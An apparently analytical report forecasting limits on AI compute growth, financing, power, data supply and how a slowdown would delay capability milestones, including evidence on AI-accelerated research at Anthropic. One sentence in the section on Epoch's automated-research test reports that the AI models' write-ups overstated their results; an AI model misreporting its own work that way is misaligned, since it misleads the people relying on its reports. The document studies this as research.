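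Conventional transistors will stop improving well before then, since they leak current and their wiring wastes energy as heat. Four more years of 40% annual improvement would raise work per watt less than fourfold, so chips would reach this limit by 2030 only if they were already within fourfold of it today. Gains from less precise arithmetic will run out sooner. Moving from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubled the work per watt, and developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times. Epoch's 2024 study put the long-run improvement without such steps at 28% a year, which would lower the last row of the table from 1.4 to about 1.3.

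### Money

AI capital spending was approaching \$1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Most of it came from a few cloud companies. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Since 2023, spending had grown about 70% a year and cash flow 23%. The two trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth depending on which data Epoch fitted. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment site, reported that spending had already overtaken cash flow in the second quarter.

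The companies remained profitable, so the crossing only means that further growth depends on savings, lenders or shareholders. On Epoch's trends, Oracle had already crossed and Microsoft would not until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, fell from about \$26 billion to \$1.2 billion in a year, although operating cash flow rose 30%. The Decoder reported that Alphabet has raised \$85 billion by selling shares.

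AI developers have much less cash than these companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed a \$50 billion expansion announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than \$9 billion a year. Investors lent \$34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt, and the chips are the collateral. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, promised to cover most losses on \$30 billion of the loans. Another \$15.2 billion went to five data-centre projects, and Google partly guaranteed the rent.

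The loans without Broadcom's guarantee show how lenders saw Anthropic itself. Lenders provided \$4.5 billion of these loans at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest guaranteed portion. The guarantee accounts for at most the 2.75-percentage-point difference, because the cheaper loans also get repaid first. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading labs' growth.

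That conclusion is convincing for 2026 but less so for the end of the decade. The equipment and buildings in these deals cost up to about \$45 billion per GW, and the same lenders hope to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. At that cost, 20 GW would take about \$900 billion, 18 times the sum in the case study. Google and Broadcom also earn money from AI, so a fall in demand would hurt them just when lenders called on their guarantees. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck, alongside a panel of executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both views can be right, since lenders probably offer smaller companies worse terms.

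Goldman expects about \$7.6 trillion of capital spending between 2026 and 2031. If spending starts at \$1 trillion in 2026, reaching that total requires growth of only about 10% a year if the period counts as six years, or 20% if it counts as five. Compute would still grow for a while. The invented example below assumes that the world's stock of compute triples in 2026, spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, which is roughly the historical rate.

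| Year | Compute added (million H100-equivalents) | Total at year end | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 60 | 3.0× |
| 2027 | 52 | 112 | 1.9× |
| 2028 | 68 | 180 | 1.6× |
| 2029 | 88 | 267 | 1.5× |

This example assumes that no chips retire, so it somewhat overstates the growth. Even so, most of the slowdown happens in the first year after spending levels off.

### When the leading labs run out of room

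The leading labs can grow faster than the world's supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Starting from 20%, the two labs' share after $t$ years is

$$\text{share}=0.20\times\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

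| Years | World grows 3× a year | World grows 2.2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 36% |
| 2 | 36% | 66% |
| 3 | 47% | over 100% |
| 4 | 63% | |
| 5 | 84% | |

Epoch rounds the five-year figure to about 80%. The following year, the labs would need more compute than exists, so either their compute would grow only as fast as the world's or the world would have to build faster. Epoch estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. If spending were \$1 trillion in 2027, merely doubling it each year would bring it to \$8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

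The right-hand column assumes less generously that spending grows 70% a year and that each dollar buys 30% more compute each year. Annual additions then grow 2.2-fold a year, and the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. Under this assumption, the labs run out of room to grow before the end of 2028. They also run out in about three years if the five largest developers, which together had less than half of the world's compute, all try to grow fourfold.

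A compute shortage would affect other users before the two leading labs. In the threefold case, the compute available to everyone else grows 2.8-fold in the first year but only 1.3-fold in the fifth, so rental prices would rise and smaller developers would complain before either lab slowed down. The calculation fails if the labs' revenue stops growing so quickly, because they would then slow down while plenty of compute was still available.

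### Physical limits and removable delays

Of these obstacles, only chip efficiency is a hard physical limit. Most of the others are delays. The durations below come from Epoch AI's 2024 study, its separate analysis of lead times, and the reports on the grid and memory.

| Obstacle | Typical delay | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a power plant to the US grid | About 5 years | Auctions for places in the queue, or connections that the operator can interrupt at peak times |
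| New transmission line | About 10 years | Faster permits, or data centres near existing plants |
| Large transformer | Up to 2 years | More factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | At least until the end of 2027 | New production lines |
| New factory for leading chips | 4 to 5 years | Permits obtained before the money is committed |

AI developers can pay heavily to avoid delays in power supply. Epoch estimated in 2024 that even if they funded all their own power plants, electricity would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. Money is less effective against local opposition. Developers have cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects in the US and elsewhere since January 2026, and Goldman linked 76 of them to such opposition. Companies can build elsewhere, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that North America's share of newly proposed capacity fell from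 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. However, proposing a project costs little, and many proposed projects will never be built.

### Seeing a slowdown in advance

Large data centres take so long to build that forecasters can already count much of the next two years' capacity. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and permits that a site takes between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Forecasters can compare its September 2026 list of expected record sites with a continued doubling every ten months.

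| Expected date | Site | Planned power | Ten-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,531 MW | 1,400 MW |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,676 MW | 2,800 MW |
| May 2028 | Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 3,800 MW |

Under these plans, the record stays on trend until early 2027 and then falls behind, doubling about every 17 months over the whole period. This is an early sign of slower growth at the largest sites, but only a weak sign of slower growth in total compute, because companies can build more sites of the same size. Epoch's 2024 study also found that they could spread one training run across several sites.

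The list also leaves out projects that have not started construction. In June 2026, Epoch's list of record computing capacities had no entries between July 2026 and October 2027. By September, its power list included the expansion of Colossus 2, due in February 2027. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, so a gap a year ahead can still be filled, while a gap only a few months ahead is much stronger evidence of a slowdown.

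Epoch predicted that longer lead times would slow investment in compute. A lab can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes years to build, and a project with around \$300 billion of compute may need new chip factories. Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money must therefore wait longer at each step, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

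The prediction has not come true so far. When Epoch made it, OpenAI's compute, measured by cost, was growing about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend \$50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Investors evidently committed money before seeing the returns on earlier projects, as did the lenders in Anthropic's case.

Forecasters can see a shortage of chip factories coming furthest in advance. A factory that takes four or five years to build will make few chips before 2031 if construction hasn't started by the end of 2026. A credit squeeze would come with the least warning, because lenders can withdraw within weeks. Data centers that are already funded would mostly still open, so a squeeze in 2027 would cut orders for chips and turbines immediately but slow the growth of working compute about a year later.

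## How much would slower compute growth delay each capability?

If the growth rate of compute halved, the length of software tasks that AI systems can handle would probably grow at about half its present rate, unless AI-assisted research made up the difference. Compute would grow about 1.7-fold each year instead of threefold, so two years would bring about as much growth as one year does now. A milestone one year away at the start of the slowdown would take two years to reach. The IEA's electricity projection would allow roughly 1.7-fold annual growth. But progress in 2026 was faster than this proportional rule predicts, so the rule probably overstates the delay for software and mathematics.

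### From compute growth to longer tasks

The rule comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They connect METR's time horizon to a developer's compute in three steps. First, the horizon $h$ is a power of effective compute:

$$h \propto (AC)^{\gamma}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the multiplier from better algorithms. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the horizon responds. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. Writing $g$ for the logarithmic growth rate of each quantity, this becomes

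$$g_h = \gamma\,(g_A + g_C)$$

Whitfill and colleagues infer the power law from past trends. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew exponentially at steady rates, which in their model can happen only if $\gamma$ is constant.

The second step explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which take compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}E^{\lambda}$$

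The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra progress more experiments bring, and $b$ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{b}$. This rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{b}\,g_E$$

If experimental compute stayed fixed, algorithmic progress would keep slowing. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for $\lambda/b$ at OpenAI, which means algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

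In the third step, training and experimental compute grow at the same rate $g$:

$$g_h = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{b}\right)g \approx 0.89\,g$$

The factors multiplying $g$ are constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Slower compute growth slows the horizon's growth in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If investment in hardware stopped growing and chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would eventually grow only 2.2-fold a year in this model. The earlier figure of 4.5-fold assumed that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year even if compute growth slowed.

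For example, a model with a 16-hour horizon would need 3.4 doublings to reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that would take about 24 months. If compute's growth rate halved at the start, each doubling would take 14 months, and the total would be about 47 months.

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which spending follows the historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI systems would then reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success, the delay is about seven years.

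### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the first step is right, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

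A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level. But the trend flattened at the top. This may be partly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, although the largest has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Training a big model on too little text wastes compute. Correcting for this raised the variation explained to 95%, but some of the flattening remained.

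When Whitfill and colleagues let the returns to compute diminish as the data suggested, the predicted delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. The data came from two model families from 2024, which provide little evidence about models that developers train heavily with reinforcement learning.

The projected dates have already proved too late. Models such as GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about one working week in 2026, while the seven-month trend predicted this for around the start of 2028. Faster growth in spending explains some of the difference. If OpenAI's spending on compute grows threefold a year instead of 2.2-fold, and each dollar still buys 30% more compute every year, the proportional rule shortens the doubling time from seven months to 5.4. The latest reported doubling time is even shorter, at 3.6 months, so something other than compute seems to have contributed,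 though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's spending includes the cost of serving customers. The rule is still useful for estimating how much a slowdown would delay capabilities relative to whatever trend holds at the time.

### Why long and highly reliable tasks lose most

A slowdown in compute growth delays only the milestones not yet reached when it begins, which are the harder ones. Suppose the growth rate halves after $s$ months, and a milestone was due after $T$ months, where $T > s$. The remaining $T-s$ months of progress then take twice as long, so the milestone arrives $T-s$ months late.

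Requiring higher reliability delays a milestone. On METR's original tasks, a model's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 80% takes about 2.3 more doublings of the horizon. The invented example below assumes that the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every seven months, and that compute's growth rate halves after 24 months.

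| Milestone | Doublings needed | Months on trend | Months with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2.1 | 14 | 14 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 4.4 | 31 | 37 |
| One-year tasks, 50% success | 5.6 | 40 | 55 |
| One-year tasks, 80% success | 8.0 | 56 | 87 |

AI reaches 50% success on one-month tasks on time, but reaches 80% success on one-year tasks more than two and a half years late. These delays depend heavily on the pace before the slowdown. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the first three milestones arrive within 24 months, and the last slips by less than five months. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow around 2028 to 2031 needs to decide first whether the fast trend of 2026 will last until then.

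The same arithmetic applies to other capabilities that depend on frontier models. Computer use was about two years behind software in METR's comparison of domains, so if growth halved and both reached the same task length after the slowdown began, computer use would be delayed two years more than software. At one doubling every 20 months, self-driving would take five and a half years to reach a tenfold longer horizon, or 11 years if growth halved. The rule fits self-driving less well, because driving software also depends on road data and on the computer inside the car.

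A slowdown would hardly affect some capabilities. Political persuasion has gained far more from specialised training and better prompts than from extra training compute, and a drug programme waiting for laboratory tests is limited by those tests rather than by compute.

### Faster progress without a bigger training run

The model leaves out research labour and treats experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, so more or better researchers would not speed up progress in the model. This assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues made the assumption for simplicity and tested it in an appendix. When they added OpenAI's staff, which had grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

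That small correction is reasonable as long as research labour is human. It could be badly wrong if AI systems do much of the research, because effective labour can then grow far faster than any company can hire.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is surprisingly low, because GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023, and quadrupling every year would have brought the largest runs above $10^{27}$ by 2026.

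This fits badly with the assumption that training and experimental compute grow together. According to the equations above, horizon growth would fall by about half if training compute stayed flat while experimental compute kept growing at the same rate, but it rose instead. Compute still matters in Kaplan's account, since better algorithms come out of experiments, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

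The best evidence on labour is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

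METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Few people had expected the acceleration so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

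METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in that jump to human research. The case for a lasting acceleration depends partly on unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

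### How much faster the researchers became

Two calculations try to work out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves, and they start from opposite ends.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up research (Kwa 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work matter equally, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. Experiments still need compute, so Kwa raises this to the power of 0.55, labour's assumed share in research, and gets an overall speed-up of 1.8. The estimate leaves out AI's help with tasks other than coding, but it may also overstate the gain in coding, because AI may write longer code for the same job. After correcting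 for code length, most versions of Kwa's calculation put the increase in researchers' output close to twofold.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate the increase in research labour. Effective compute grows through training compute and better algorithms. If training compute kept its old pace, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Algorithmic progress also depends on experiments, so if labour and experiments have equal weight, labour must rise by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the guess to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12-fold.

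Kwa's figure is for spring and Cotra's is for autumn, and code output rose quickly in between. Still, the gap is large enough that AI was probably also helping with work other than coding, or that part of the acceleration had another cause. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) proposes that this cause was more research compute, because a company whose researchers suddenly test ideas faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves research compute as a possible contributor. After allowing for it, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, Anthropic's acceleration would fade when its research compute stopped growing, much as the Whitfill model predicts.

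### What AI researchers could not yet do alone

AI models looked much less impressive in an October 2026 test by Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked models to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on this technique, and they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

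GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method and still did not fully match it.

Both findings can be true, because METR studied people working with AI and Epoch studied AI working alone. A tool that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's pace while people still choose what to try. Bot Mutiny notes that METR did not find AI able to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". Epoch's test covers only one invention, and another might have suited the models better. Still, the result makes it less likely that AI could already keep algorithms improving at the same pace without human direction.

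### Can research labour replace experiments?

Suppose a developer had ten times as much research labour and no more chips. Researchers might choose experiments better, run smaller ones and waste fewer. Or they might simply queue for the same machines. Economists describe the two possibilities with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. With labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ equally important at the start, research output is

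$$R=\left[\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{LE}$, the version Cotra uses. The table shows how research output changes when labour grows and compute doesn't.

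| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3× | 30× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8× | 2.0× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research output. With an elasticity of 2, output keeps rising steeply.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labour and compute looked like substitutes in the basic version of their model, but like complements once they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. The second version matters because some ideas work only at large scale, and researchers can't test those on a few chips.

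Also in 2025, Tom Davidson argued in work for the research group Forethought that compute bottlenecks need not stop AI from accelerating its own development early on. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes Anthropic's doubling as evidence against the strongest bottleneck views. The table partly supports this. If labour alone made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, an elasticity of 0.5 is hard to defend, because it caps the speed-up at two times. But the cap would be higher if compute mattered less than labour at the start, and Tadepalli's argument removes the premise that labour alone caused the speed-up. Davidson also thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and changed his view on this only slightly.

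Research labour must keep growing to offset a lasting slowdown in compute growth. A single jump in labour speeds up progress only temporarily, because ideas become harder to find. The version of the Whitfill model that includes labour assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives labour two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. Suppose compute triples and research labour grows 1.6-fold each year. If compute's growth rate then halves, the model implies that labour has to grow about fivefold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend.

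Anthropic's research labour may have grown that fast in early 2026. Kwa reports that code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. Under the square-root rule, and with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, that implies research labour was growing about fivefold a year. Lines of code are an uncertain measure, so the match is partly luck. Anthropic would also have to sustain this growth every year, and even that would not be enough if the true elasticity is well below 1.

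The length of the delay depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. Suppose a milestone is 12 months away when compute's growth rate halves. If labour can replace experiments and keeps growing fivefold, the milestone still arrives after about 12 months. If extra labour has already stopped helping, it takes 24 months or more. A forecaster can test which case holds by watching a developer whose research compute is growing more slowly than before. Steady gains on hard tests would suggest that labour is replacing experiments, but only if they last longer than a year or so, because models already in development reflect earlier experiments.

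### Which capabilities would gain first

Automated research would help most in fields where experiments are small and a computer can score the results, such as programming, machine-learning engineering and mathematics. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration applies to well-specified tasks of this kind. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a training method overnight and keep those that raise the score. More efficient pretraining would help a wider range of capabilities, because it benefits every capability built on the same base model.

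The last acceleration in AI progress was uneven. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of its four measures, which is based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, progress on a task may not speed up without targeted training, even if the task can be scored automatically.

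Capabilities that depend on very large training runs would improve later because, as Davidson notes, some algorithms may prove useful only at a new scale. Robotics and laboratory science would improve later still where they lack data that computer research can't supply. For these capabilities, the proportional rule is a better first estimate of the delay, while the delay for software and mathematics could be much shorter.

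## Will training data run out?

Public text had not run out by December 2026, and a shortage of it probably won't stop general AI progress before 2030. Good text is already scarce enough to reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, but developers have learned to get more out of the same text and to generate some of their own. A lack of data is more likely to hold back AI in robotics, biology and unrecorded office work, because the web contains little that would teach a model these skills.

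To estimate when one kind of data will run out, a forecaster compares the usable stock $S$ with the amount $D$ that the largest training runs use. If use grows by a factor of $g$ a year and the stock stays fixed, the time left in years is

$$t=\frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln g}$$

The stock of text available for training is roughly fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web data grows by 3% each year while pretraining compute quadruples.

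Whether training data will run out has to be assessed separately for each capability. Text data is usually measured in tokens, pieces of text that average about 0.8 English words. English has trillions of usable tokens, but filtering web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian may leave a developer with only about 100 million, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023).

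### The stock of public text

The standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allowed for the uncertainty in each figure, gave a median of 510 trillion.

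Filtering experiments suggested that only 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, which leaves about 100 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues counted as multiplying the stock by three to five. Their main estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Most of that total is repetition, so multiplying it again for repeated training would count the repetition twice.

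The 2022 version of the study predicted that good text would run out by 2024. It counted about 10 trillion good tokens, roughly half from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Training on the same text more than once raised it again. Estimates of a data stock can therefore be too low if developers later find better ways to use data.

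Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using it all would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and is unlikely because of privacy law and competition between the owners.

### When training runs would use it all

Training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that pace, the largest would match the stock of 300 trillion tokens in 3.9 years, or about 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection based on compute, and estimated an 80% chance that datasets would grow as large as the stock between 2026 and 2032.

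The second projection relies on two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of $C$ FLOP then needs

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20k}{6}\,C}$$

tokens, where $k$ is 1 for this best ratio. At $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens.

Developers often choose a higher $k$, which means training a smaller model on more text. This produces a somewhat worse model for the same training compute, but one that is cheaper to run, which matters when millions of people use it. Meta's Llama 3 70B had a $k$ of about 10. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out by 2027 if leading developers used a $k$ of 5, and in 2025 if they used a $k$ of 100.

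The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. A pretraining run of that size would need 41 trillion tokens at the best ratio of tokens to parameters, 91 trillion at 5 times that ratio ($k=5$), and 410 trillion at 100 times ($k=100$). A developer short of text can therefore train a larger model on fewer tokens and pay more each time someone uses it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that growing models on a fixed dataset could improve them by as much as another hundredfold increase in compute would, before progress levels off.

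### What developers have disclosed since 2024

The disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and 2.4-fold annual growth would have brought the largest datasets to about 86 trillion by 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which judged the model's reasoning to be three to six months behind the leading models. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for Moonshot AI's model, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot trained the next version on another 15 trillion, including images and other media.

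Growth from 15 to 33 trillion in two years is about 1.5-fold a year. The table shows how many years it would take to grow from 33 trillion to the full stock.

| Effective stock | Use grows 1.5× a year | Use grows 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 300 trillion tokens | 5.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 8.4 years | 3.9 years |

The central estimate now ranges from about the end of 2028 to late 2031, so the 2024 forecast still looks reasonable. But the leading American labs rarely disclose their datasets, and they may use far more text than DeepSeek does.

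Datasets can grow more slowly for reasons other than a shortage of text. A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, needs only about 18 trillion tokens at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers have also moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In addition, token counts are not fully comparable between developers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, some of which span several words, and the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with other developers' tokenizers.

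### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much a repeated token is worth. Their largest had 8.7 billion parameters. After four passes over 44 billion tokens, its prediction error was only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion different tokens. They fitted the formula

$$D'=U\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ the number of passes after the first, and $D'$ the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. With their estimate of about 15 for $R^*$, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text and 16 passes are worth 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16.

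This formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with repetition, although some do, because they start to memorise the text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead add a penalty to the model's error. In its simplest form, the penalty is

$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size doubles the harm from each repeat. Lovelace and colleagues then tested both formulas' advice for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The older formula recommended a 950-million-parameter model and seven passes, while theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Their model predicted new text better.

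*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. At half value, five passes over a text are worth one pass over three times as much fresh text, and ten passes are worth one pass over 5.5 times as much. This roughly agrees with the threefold to fivefold multiplier in the stock estimate.

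The multiplier may be lower for the largest models. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Frontier developers are in a similar position because their models grow much faster than the web. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 800 times as many as the 2-billion-parameter model in the study. Still, if text use grew 2.4-fold a year, halving the multiplier would bring the exhaustion date forward by less than ten months.

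Better training methods can also reduce the amount of data needed. Kim and colleagues increased weight decay, which limits memorisation by discouraging large parameter values, to as much as 30 times the usual setting, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that with unlimited compute, this would match the standard method's best result using 5.17 times less data. Running eight models takes a lot of compute, but they trained a single small model to imitate the eight-model average and kept 83% of the benefit.

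Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also had models predict text with some of the words hidden, and estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold saving would delay a shortage by almost two years, and a 1.3-fold saving by less than four months. But Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments on 200 million tokens, about 1/165,000 of the number DeepSeek used, and projected that the savings would persist at larger scales. These studies show that compute can replace some data, but they are weak evidence of how much it can replace for frontier models.

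### Training on model output

Developers can also train on text written by models, which is plentiful. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024. The danger is model collapse, in which errors build up as each model learns from the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) recounts their finding that models eventually degrade when each generation trains only on model output.

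Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed one part of that design in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it, and the collapse no longer occurred.

Suppose, as a simple case, that each model is just an estimate of an average, and each generation draws a new sample from the previous model. If each generation discards the old data, it adds the same squared error, so the tenth generation has ten times the error of the first. If each generation keeps all the old data, the second generation's new sample is only half of the data and adds a quarter as much error, and the third adds a ninth. The total approaches but never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error.

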